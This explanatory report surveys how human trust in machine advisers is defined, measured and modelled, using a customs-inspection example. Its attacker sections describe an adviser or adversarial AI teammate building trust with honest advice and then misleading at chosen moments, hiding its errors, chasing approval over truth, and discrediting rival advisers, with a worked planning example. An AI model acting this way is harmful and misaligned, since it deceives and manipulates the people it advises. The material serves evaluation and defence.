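# Human trust in machine teammates: how it is measured and modelled, and how those models can be used to harm or protect a team

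## What trust calibration means and how it can be exploited

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a teammate and how well that teammate performs. The idea comes from research on automation, where pilots, ships' officers and plant operators decide when to leave a task to a machine and when to take it back. Researchers now also apply it to teams that take advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People adjust their trust as they watch a machine succeed and fail, consistently enough that an observer can predict part of the adjustment. A designer can use such predictions to keep trust in line with performance, while an attacker can use them to make people trust a teammate too much or too little.

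Suppose three customs analysts, Amara, Boris and Chen, decide which shipping containers to open. A machine adviser reads an X-ray image of each container and recommends "open" or "pass". Its recommendation is right for 86 of 100 containers. This accuracy is one part of its trustworthiness, which means how well a teammate actually performs and whether it works for the team's goals. Trust is each analyst's expectation that the adviser will perform well when the analyst depends on it. Amara expects about 86 right recommendations in 100, so her trust is calibrated. Boris expects 99, which is overtrust, and Chen expects 60, which is undertrust. Reliance is the observable act of following the recommendation or letting the machine decide without looking at the image.

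How much people rely on an agent often differs from how much they trust it. With a long queue of lorries outside, Chen may pass containers on the adviser's recommendation although she trusts it little. Boris may ignore an adviser he trusts because opening its window takes longer than reading the image himself. John Lee and Katrina See therefore treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour in *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition. In their account, a person trusts an agent when he or she expects it to help with some goal while the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Beliefs about the agent shape that attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which the person acts on only if workload, time and self-confidence allow. Someone who sees only reliance can therefore misjudge trust, and any measure of calibration has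 to deal with this difficulty.

### Appropriate trust, misuse and disuse

Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of task. Suppose that 80 of the 100 containers hold a single kind of cargo and the adviser is right on 76 of them, but it is right on only 10 of the 20 mixed loads. Amara, who expects 86 per cent everywhere, is right about the average but nine points too low on simple loads and 36 points too high on mixed ones. A smuggler who knew this would pack mixed loads. Amara's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust.

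They also describe two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust differs between particular functions or modes. Amara, for example, might trust the adviser's image reading but doubt its check of the paperwork. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment, for instance by dropping while a scanner is out of alignment and returning after the repair. An attacker can exploit low functional specificity, because damaging one function can also reduce trust in others that still deserve it.

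Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it, and whether its use fits that intent). People also infer one from another, taking a long run of good performance as a sign of a sound process, and a sound process as a sign of a benign purpose. Trust based on only one of these is fragile, and drawing on several tends to make it stable. The inference from performance to purpose is the weak point when a team includes a hostile machine, because a machine that works for somebody else can have an excellent record until it acts against the team.

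The usual terms for the failures that follow from poor calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

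Lee and See give cases of both too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

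False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, or how often the thing to be detected occurs. Suppose one container in 1,000 holds contraband, and an alarm catches every such container but also goes off for 1 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 containers, it sounds about eleven times, and ten of those alarms are false. Analysts who open ten harmless containers for every one that holds contraband may well start to ignore the alarm, even though it classifies 99 per cent of containers correctly.

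The practice of describing people's attitudes to machines as trust, a word for relations between people, owes much to the human factors researcher Bonnie Muir. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir's papers of 1987 and 1994 combined two earlier accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber saw trust as a set of expectations, including that others will perform their roles competently and meet their responsibilities. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that, as a relationship develops, trust rests first on predictable behaviour, then on dependable character, and finally on faith.

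Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested Muir's model of trust on operators of a simulated milk pasteurizing plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did no harm to the plant's output. Faith predicted trust best at the start and predictability best at the end, the reverse of the order Muir had proposed. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve students, dependability was the best predictor throughout, so the order in which the bases of trust develop remains unsettled. That order matters less to an attacker than the finding that visible errors lower trust.

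### What an attacker can want

One aim is to make people abandon a reliable machine. An attacker can do this by causing errors that the analysts notice, which suits an outsider who cannot alter the adviser but can corrupt its inputs. A smuggler's accomplice could line harmless containers with metal shapes that look like weapons on an X-ray. The adviser recommends "open", the analysts find nothing, and after enough false alarms they go back to judging the images alone. The accomplice must know which inputs make the adviser fail and which failures the analysts will discover, and needs some rough sign that they have stopped relying on it, such as a change in which containers they open. Someone who controls the adviser can get the same result by making it give bad advice. A machine acting on its own account has less reason to discredit its own advice, because it would lose its influence, but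 it could discredit a second adviser or a human colleague.

Making people accept a bad machine requires hiding its errors. The natural attacker is someone who controls the machine or how it presents its answers, such as a vendor who wants to keep a contract or an intruder who has swapped the model for a worse one. This attacker can display high confidence, attach fluent explanations or fill the trial period with easy cases. Someone who can only influence the inputs could still arrange the easy cases. The attacker most needs to observe when the team learns the right answer. If nobody opens the containers that the adviser passed, nobody discovers a missed shipment, and a poor adviser can look flawless. A learned program could also learn to hide its errors without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded the analysts' approval and that approval did not depend on the truth.

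The most demanding aim is to build trust with good advice and then use it to pass off wrong advice. The attacker must know the right answers well enough to give good advice at first, keep a running estimate of how far each analyst would follow the adviser, and recognise which decision is worth using that trust on. A person who controls the machine may be able to do all of this. The machine itself may be able to as well, if it sees every case and every response. It is then an adversarial teammate, a machine that the team takes for a helper but that acts to lower the team's performance. A later experiment placed such a machine in trivia teams with people. An outsider who corrupts inputs can carry out a simpler version by waiting while the adviser's ordinary accuracy builds trust, then interfering only with the shipment that matters.

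### Planning with a model of the other party

Exploiting trust at the right moment requires choosing a sequence of actions. The standard way to model such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next. The action is what the decision-maker does in that state. The transition is the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each step by the decision-maker's goal. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so any history that matters has to be part of the state.

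A small example shows why planning helps an attacker. The state is Boris's trust, which is either high or low, and the adviser's actions are to advise honestly or to mislead. Boris follows the advice when his trust is high and ignores it when his trust is low. Misleading him while trust is high turns it low, and one honest answer restores it. The attacker's reward is 1 for each wrong decision Boris adopts and 0 otherwise.

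With three containers left and trust high, an attacker who misleads every time gets one wrong decision, since Boris stops listening after the first. Misleading, then advising honestly, then misleading again gets two. A planner, meaning an algorithm that compares possible sequences of actions by their predicted results, finds this by working backwards from the last container. If Vₖ(s) is the best total reward obtainable from state s with k steps left, and V₀ is zero, then

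Vₖ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

where R is the reward for action a, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each action gets credit for its immediate reward plus the value of the position it leads to. The same calculation serves a helper. If the reward is 1 for each *right* decision, the planner looks for the advice that gets the most out of the team, and nothing else in the method has to change.

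In the example, the transitions are simple and known. For real analysts they are unknown, so the decision-maker has to estimate them from records of what the adviser said, whether it was right, and what the person did next. A trust model is a formula or learned program that predicts trust or reliance from such records. The decision-maker uses it to simulate several courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, observes the response, and plans again. This is called model-based manipulation when the purpose is to move people towards the manipulator's own goal.

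The approach has two weaknesses. A small error in the trust model grows as the planner looks further ahead. The planner also cannot observe trust directly, so it works from an estimate based on reliance. The version of the framework that treats the state as hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

### How people's reactions change an attack

Most research on attacks against AI ignores the people who use it. It studies adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model err without looking odd to people, and counts an attack as successful when the model's answer changes. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on the subject from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They argue that in a human-AI team, fooling the model is only half of a successful attack, because the person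 must also accept the wrong answer. Attacks also limit themselves, because each visible error lowers people's trust in the model, and once they stop using it, the attacker can no longer influence them through it.

How quickly this happens depends on the circumstances. Fan and colleagues expect people to check the AI little in low-risk work such as sorting e-mail, and closely in slow, costly decisions such as approving a loan. They see a danger in urgent work, where people may skip the checks even though the stakes are high. However, some of the studies they cite found people more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences, whereas their formula predicts more caution.

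To study timing, they model a person who works through a series of tasks with a level of trust T, updated after each one:

Tᵢ₊₁ = α · Tᵢ + (1 − α) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the person's evaluation of the machine on the latest task, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the past. The paper calls T reliance, but this report calls it trust and uses "reliance" for the act that follows. If T reaches a threshold, the person adopts the machine's answer; otherwise the person decides alone. The attacker knows the whole procedure and can corrupt the machine's answer on chosen tasks, but cannot deceive the person directly. The attack score is the average error over all tasks.

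Their simulations use ten tasks, a machine that errs 20 per cent of the time and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time. Putting those rates into their formulas, and counting every attacked answer as wrong, gives these scores:

| Tasks attacked | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| First only | 0.19 |
| Last only | 0.28 |
| First two | 0.19 |
| Last two | 0.27 |
| First and last, with the person deciding alone on tasks 2 to 5 | 0.32 |

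An attack on the first task leaves the team slightly better off than no attack, because it makes the person go back to relying on their own better judgement. A second attack straight after the first achieves nothing. Attacking first and last works best because honest answers in between restore trust, as in the example with Boris.

These rankings depend on whether the person or the machine has better judgement. If the person erred 30 per cent of the time, a single attack on the first task would score 0.37, while one on the last task would still score 0.28. An attacker therefore does more harm by making people abandon a machine they need than by waiting to deceive them.

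Fan and colleagues simulated every number of attacks from zero to ten. Two attacks did the most damage, and more attacks either did no further damage or reduced it. Less accurate people and people with a low threshold for trust were more vulnerable, and the person's accuracy mattered more than the machine's.

These results come from simulations without human subjects, and some of the behaviour follows from the model's assumptions. The derivation of the formulas assumes a low α, so that one bad experience is enough for the person to lose trust, but the simulations set α at 0.8, which moves trust only a fifth of the way towards the latest evaluation. The simulated person also gives the machine a low evaluation whenever they distrust and override it, which helps distrust persist. The self-limiting effect is plausible given what Muir and Moray saw in their operators, but the best number of attacks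 depends on these settings. The model also contains only one person, so it doesn't cover a team like Amara, Boris and Chen, who can see whose advice the others follow.

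## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs an estimate of a person's trust and a record of how well the machine performed on the same decisions. The record is often harder to get. In the customs example, someone has to open a random sample of the containers that the adviser passed. To estimate trust, the evaluator can ask people or watch what they do. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use. Most were questionnaires and records of behaviour, and a few were based on physiological signals such as heart rate. Questionnaires are the easiest to add to an existing task, and evaluators usually start with them.

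### Questionnaires

In the most cited trust questionnaire, people rate twelve statements of trust or distrust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. It comes from a report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. An evaluator can reverse the distrust ratings and combine all twelve into one score, or keep separate scores for trust and distrust.

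The single score places trust and distrust at opposite ends of one line. Some later studies found that they vary separately, which makes sense if an analyst can admire the adviser's record and still distrust its vendor. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested whether the questionnaire skews answers, and Kohn and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the questionnaire makes trust look higher than it is. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales add that the developers tested single words, and that nobody reported how these became the statements in the finished scale. Even so, the scale has a history of use that researchers' own scales lack. Kohn and colleagues found that these custom scales, often a single question, were more common than any published one, which makes results hard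 to compare between studies.

None of these scores measures calibration on its own. An average of 5.2 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an adviser's accuracy of 86 per cent. An evaluator can check whether such a score changes when the machine gets better or worse, but measuring the gap between trust and performance requires a question in the same units as performance, such as "How many of the next 100 recommendations will be right?", asked separately for simple and mixed loads. One published scale for robots works roughly this way, since people estimate the percentage of the time that the robot will behave as described. The answer still doesn't show whose interests the person thinks the machine serves.

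### Ratings during the task

A questionnaire at the end of a shift depends on memory and gives one score for the whole shift. If Chen's trust collapsed after three false alarms and recovered by the afternoon, that score might not show it. Evaluators who need to see such changes repeat one short question throughout the task. Muir and Moray's operators, for instance, rated their trust on a 100-point scale. In an even shorter version, people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since they last answered, which they can do dozens of times in a session.

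Repeated ratings provide data for models that predict trust, and an evaluator can plot the ratings against the machine's reliability over the same period to see how far trust lags behind. But giving ratings interrupts people, which can change how they do the task. A single question may also be less dependable than a full scale, so Kohn and colleagues advise taking the question from a longer, validated scale. Asking about self-confidence also helps, because people tend to leave a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. For example, Chen may follow an adviser she rates at 60 out of 100 if she rates her own ability to spot mixed loads at 50.

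### Counting what people do with advice

Records of behaviour interrupt nobody if the software already stores each recommendation and each decision. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, who measured the effect of attacks on an AI adviser, used two common fractions:

Reliance fraction = decisions that end with the machine's answer ÷ all decisions

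Switch fraction = decisions in which the person first disagreed and then adopted the machine's answer ÷ all decisions in which the person first disagreed

Some papers, such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), call the first one the agreement fraction. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right, so neither can reveal miscalibration. Two further measures bring in the truth:

Overreliance = decisions that end with the machine's wrong answer ÷ all wrong recommendations

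Underreliance = decisions that end against the machine's right answer ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose two new analysts, Dina and Emil, judge the same 100 containers, first alone and then with the adviser's recommendation. They give the same first answers, 70 of which are right, while the adviser is right on 86 containers. When the advice matches their first answer, they keep it.

| First answer | Advice | Containers | Dina ends with the machine's answer | Emil ends with the machine's answer |
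|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 22 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 92 | 92 |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Dina | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance fraction | 92/100 = 0.92 | 92/100 = 0.92 |
| Switch fraction | 24/32 = 0.75 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
| Overreliance | 8/14 = 0.57 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
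| Underreliance | 2/86 = 0.02 | 6/86 = 0.07 |
| Right final decisions | 90 | 82 |

Dina and Emil follow the machine equally often, but Dina mostly follows it when it is right. When Emil disagrees with it, he accepts its answer three times in four, whether it is right or wrong. Dina does better than the machine alone, and Emil does worse.

### Why the first answer has to be on record

Dina's overreliance of 0.57 makes her look more careless than she was. Of the eight errors it counts, six were on containers she had already judged wrongly before she saw the advice, so the machine misled her only twice. An evaluator who had recorded only her final decisions could still compute the reliance fraction, overreliance, underreliance and accuracy, but could not compute the switch fraction or estimate how often the advice corrected or misled her.

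For this reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out every case in which the advice confirms the first answer. They compute two rates from the disagreements:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

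Dina scores 22/24 = 0.92 on the first and 6/8 = 0.75 on the second. Emil scores 0.75 and 0.25. For advice from language models, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two measures into one ratio, the rate at which people adopt right advice divided by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. Dina's ratio is about 3.7. Emil's is 1, meaning that he adopts right and wrong advice at the same rate.

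This approach has spread quickly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Twenty recorded a first answer, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. Ten others followed the older practice of counting a wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, regardless of the person's first answer. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from two papers should therefore check which cases each paper counted.

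Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was normally right 86 per cent of the time. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the program was wrong on half of them. One group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the program. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without explanations and 39 per cent with them. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without explanations and 69 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow more advice.

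That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The rise was barely statistically significant, and failing to detect a fall in self-reliance does not show that there was none. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern but interprets it more cautiously. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. Because the effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, the paper does not conclude that explanations made people better at telling one from the other.

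### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Emil's low score could mean that he adopts the machine's answers too often, or that he adopts them about as often as he should but on the wrong containers. Telling him the machine's accuracy could correct the first fault but might do little for the second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two faults by comparing a real person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's first answer and the machine's.

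They define the reliance level as the probability that the person ends with the machine's answer, given that it differs from the first one. In the example, this equals the switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is what the team would score by always following whichever party is better on average. Here that is the machine, with 86.
- R, the benchmark, is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case. If the images contain enough information to settle every disagreement, R is 94, because on six containers both answers are wrong.
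- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who adopts the machine's answer exactly as often as the real person does, but on the best-chosen cases.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference between the first two, Δ = R − R₀, is the most that combining person and machine could add. It serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

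The ideal decision-maker would side with the machine in 24 of the 32 disagreements, which is how often Dina and Emil do. Boris, given the same first answers, sides with it in all 32.

| | B | Rᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 90 | 94 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Emil | 82 | 94 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Boris | 86 | 86 | 1 | 0 |

Emil relies on the adviser the right amount, so all of his loss comes from picking the wrong cases. Boris loses only by relying on it too much, since he follows it in every case. He still does better than Emil, because following a good adviser every time is better than following it at random.

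Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that the adviser's explanations had caused overreliance. People did follow the adviser more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, and the explanations reduced neither kind of loss.

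Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, also asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so a design like this can't show whether people add anything to a machine. Participants who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy still discriminated better than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, though reliance losses were similar.

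The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. If each container appears only once in the data, a program can use hindsight to pick the right choice for it, which overstates both the ideal decision-maker's performance and the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this high estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more conservative one, and report that their conclusions held.

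The method also requires people to answer before they see the advice, which could change how they treat it. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. Their accuracy did not clearly differ depending on whether they made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which is somewhat reassuring. In a busy customs hall, an evaluator could ask for first answers on a random sample of containers and accept some loss of precision.

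### When stated trust and behaviour come apart

Questionnaires only partly predict behaviour, so they cannot replace this counting. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed AI advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in stated trust therefore accounted for about 18 per cent (0.425 squared) of the differences in how much people followed the advice. People with lower scores were somewhat more likely to consult the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Such checking can reveal distrust even when the person eventually agrees with the machine.

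People's behaviour can also change while their stated trust stays about the same. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the group that received explanations followed more of the correct advice, but its average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 in the group without explanations. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have missed the effect of the explanations.

In a well-known experiment with a staged fire, people seemed to ignore their experience of a robot's poor performance. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. Smaller follow-up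 trials varied the robot's failures. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

This result shows that participants relied on the robot. People often cite it as proof of overtrust, but the reasons participants followed are uncertain. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that participants may have guessed there was no real danger, followed out of politeness or thought that the experiment required it. Many were young students, who may be readier than others to trust technology. The group was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just guided them badly, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in eighteen. And because everyone followed, the main experiment couldn't show whether the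 earlier mistakes had lowered trust, but not enough to make anyone refuse.

In the follow-up trials, only an error during the emergency itself stopped people from following the machine, which suggests that the timing of an error matters. An evaluator who tests a machine in calm conditions and asks people afterwards about their trust may therefore learn little about what they will do under pressure.

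### Calibrated trust or team performance

Researchers disagree about what evaluators should aim for. Many want reliance to be right case by case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the common definition that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Others judge reliance by the team's results. Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance case by case but call it appropriate only if the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Dina meets that standard, but the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment did not, because they did not do significantly better with advice than alone.

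The case for measuring performance is clearest when one party is far better. Schemmer and colleagues cite an example from Wang and colleagues (2008), in which the automation is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 50 per cent. The person should always follow the automation unless they can recognise a pattern in its rare errors. Trying to pick out random errors only adds mistakes, as it did for Emil. Judging each case by its outcome also counts some reasonable decisions as errors. If the adviser is right on nine out of ten containers of a certain kind and nothing marks out the tenth, following it there is reasonable, yet it counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to a contradiction. A team that does worse than its machine alone seems to rely on it too little, yet most of the team's errors are classified as overreliance.

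Defenders of calibration worry about what happens when the machine changes. Raees and Papangelis consider someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system to be merely complying with it, even when the results are good. Kohn and colleagues treat calibration as a safety issue because miscalibrated trust leads to misuse and disuse.

The container example supports them when someone may be tampering with the machine. Suppose an intruder corrupts the advice on ten of the 62 containers where person and machine were both right. Boris follows every recommendation, so his score falls from 86 to 76. If Dina still rejects three-quarters of the wrong advice that contradicts her correct first answers, her score falls only from 90 to about 87. They would have scored four points apart in a test before the attack, but the attack widens the gap to more than eleven.

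Team performance is therefore a good target when the test cases resemble the ones the team will face, including those where the machine fails. Average performance over a period when the machine was honest and reliable is weak evidence of how well the team resists bad advice. Relative self-reliance measures part of that resistance, but only if the test contains enough wrong advice, and a very accurate machine gives little. An evaluator can include more, as Schemmer and colleagues did by choosing reviews so that the program was wrong on half of them. However, people who notice the added errors may trust the machine less during the test and look more sceptical than they would be at work.

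## Modelling how one person's trust changes

Once a few analysts have rated their trust repeatedly, an evaluator can fit a trust model to the ratings and use it to estimate trust at times when no rating was collected. The simplest models use only the machine's successes and failures as input. Others also use the person's actions, such as overriding the machine or rejecting its advice.

Experiments have shown three patterns that a good model should reproduce. First, trust carries over from one moment to the next, so Chen's trust this morning is a good guide to her trust this afternoon. John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) found this with a simulated pasteurizing plant, where participants could run each of two pumps and a heater by hand or automatically. Second, failures usually move trust more than successes do, a finding that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) traces to Lee and Moray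 and to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012). Third, trust settles with experience. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) observed this in the average trust of people who worked with simulated drones, but an average can level off while some individuals' trust keeps changing.

### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any faults in the pumps. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives their equation as:

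Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t − 1) + A₁ · Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ · Performance(t − 1) + A₂ · Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ · Fault(t − 1) + a(t)

The weight φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. A₁ and A₂ set the effects of performance and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ adjust those effects for the previous trial. A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. The term a(t) is random variation.

Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Leaving the other terms aside, trust is still 16 points lower after one trial, 13 after two and 10 after three. This fits the first of four experiments in John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which he found that the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials.

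In a later experiment, Lee used a time-series model to predict how much operators used the automatic controllers. It accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance, depending on the controller. The model predicted reliance well, but it used self-confidence and each operator's personal bias as well as trust, so trust alone doesn't account for its accuracy.

Fitting Lee and Moray's equation requires a trust rating on every trial and a record of output and faults. The equation is linear, so it is easy to interpret, but it assumes that a fault has the same immediate effect on trust on the second trial as on the two-hundredth. It can also predict trust values outside the limits of the scale.

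Later researchers have kept the linear form and changed the details. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) used a linear model with normally distributed noise for a robot that cleared a table with people. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a switched linear model, which changes from one linear equation to another as conditions change. This lets trust fall faster after bad performance than it rises after good performance, and each coefficient is still easy to interpret. The model can also use several past values of trust, not just the latest, and each supervisor has their own version of the update.

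### Estimating trust between ratings

Someone steering a drone can't stop every few seconds to rate their trust. Xu and Dudek (2015) therefore designed OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which estimates trust from things a robot can observe. Xu (2016) explains how it works in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*.

OPTIMo divides time into short windows and makes each estimate in two steps. It first predicts the new level of trust from the old one and from the robot's performance p:

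Expected trust(k) = trust(k − 1) + b + w₁ · p(k) + w₂ · [p(k) − p(k − 1)]

Here b is a constant drift, w₁ is the effect of current performance and w₂ is the effect of a change in performance. All three differ from person to person. The model represents trust as a set of probabilities, one for each of 300 narrow bands between 0 and 1, rather than as a single value.

OPTIMo then corrects these probabilities based on what the supervisor did. People take over from a robot more often when their trust is low or falling, so an intervention makes the low trust bands more likely. The supervisor may also press a button to report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or may give a rating at the end of a session. OPTIMo accounts separately for interventions unrelated to trust, such as when the supervisor wants the robot to follow a different road.

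In the model fitted to one participant, predicted trust fell faster during failures than it rose during successes. It rose by 0.0064 every three seconds while the robot did well. It fell by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.0089 every three seconds after that, until the robot recovered.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. He fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings from the last five. Researchers usually measure error in such tests with the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. On a scale from 0 to 1, OPTIMo's RMSE was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one estimate per session.

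Lee and Moray's model had an RMSE of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person separately, but only 0.14 when he pooled everyone's data and added a measure of performance that a robot wouldn't normally have. With these changes, the simpler model did slightly better than OPTIMo's fast version. Each person had supplied just five ratings for fitting, which is hardly enough to estimate several coefficients. OPTIMo could compensate for the few ratings by using a continuous record of interventions and button presses. Even so, its predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants. With five ratings per person in the test, a correlation has to be very high to reach significance, so this result is weak evidence for or against OPTIMo's accuracy.

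### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model in which trust settles by itself. They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. Each success of the machine adds a weight w_s to a, and each failure adds a weight w_f to b. If both parameters start at 1, then after n_s successes and n_f failures

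trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s · n_s, 1 + w_f · n_f)

Guo and Yang take the mean of this distribution as their prediction. Suppose Chen gives failures twice the weight of successes, with w_s = 1 and w_f = 2. After eight successes and two failures, her trust follows Beta(9, 5), which has a mean of 9/14, or 0.64, compared with the machine's success rate of 0.80.

Her trust would stay below the success rate however long she worked with the machine. If the machine succeeds with probability r, mean trust in this model approaches

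r · w_s ÷ [r · w_s + (1 − r) · w_f]

For the customs adviser, which is right 86 per cent of the time, that comes to 0.75. Only someone who weighted successes and failures equally would end up at 0.86. The lower figure isn't necessarily undertrust, since Guo and Yang's participants rated their trust rather than predicting how often the drones would be right.

The cost of a failure depends on how much evidence Chen already has. After eight straight successes, one failure lowers her mean trust from 0.90 to 0.75. After 80, it lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.96. If m is the mean before the failure, the fall is

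m · w_f ÷ (a + b + w_f)

The numerator of this fraction is about the same in both cases. The denominator is 12 after eight successes and 84 after 80, because it still includes every earlier success. A failure therefore lowers trust less after a long good record. If people really behave this way, an adviser that was honest for months could give a few wrong answers and lose little trust.

Under this formula, people can also react more strongly to failures than to successes without giving failures extra weight. If both weights are 1, then after eight straight successes another success raises mean trust only from 0.90 to 0.91, because it is already near its maximum of 1, while a failure lowers it to 0.82. When trust is low, a success can change it more than a failure does, even for someone like Chen, whose failure weight is 2. After two failures and no successes, her mean trust is 0.17. A third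 failure would lower it by 0.04, but a success would raise it by 0.12. To find out whether people weigh failures more heavily, a researcher therefore has to estimate the weights instead of comparing the sizes of people's reactions. Guo and Yang did this and found that w_f was larger than w_s for most participants.

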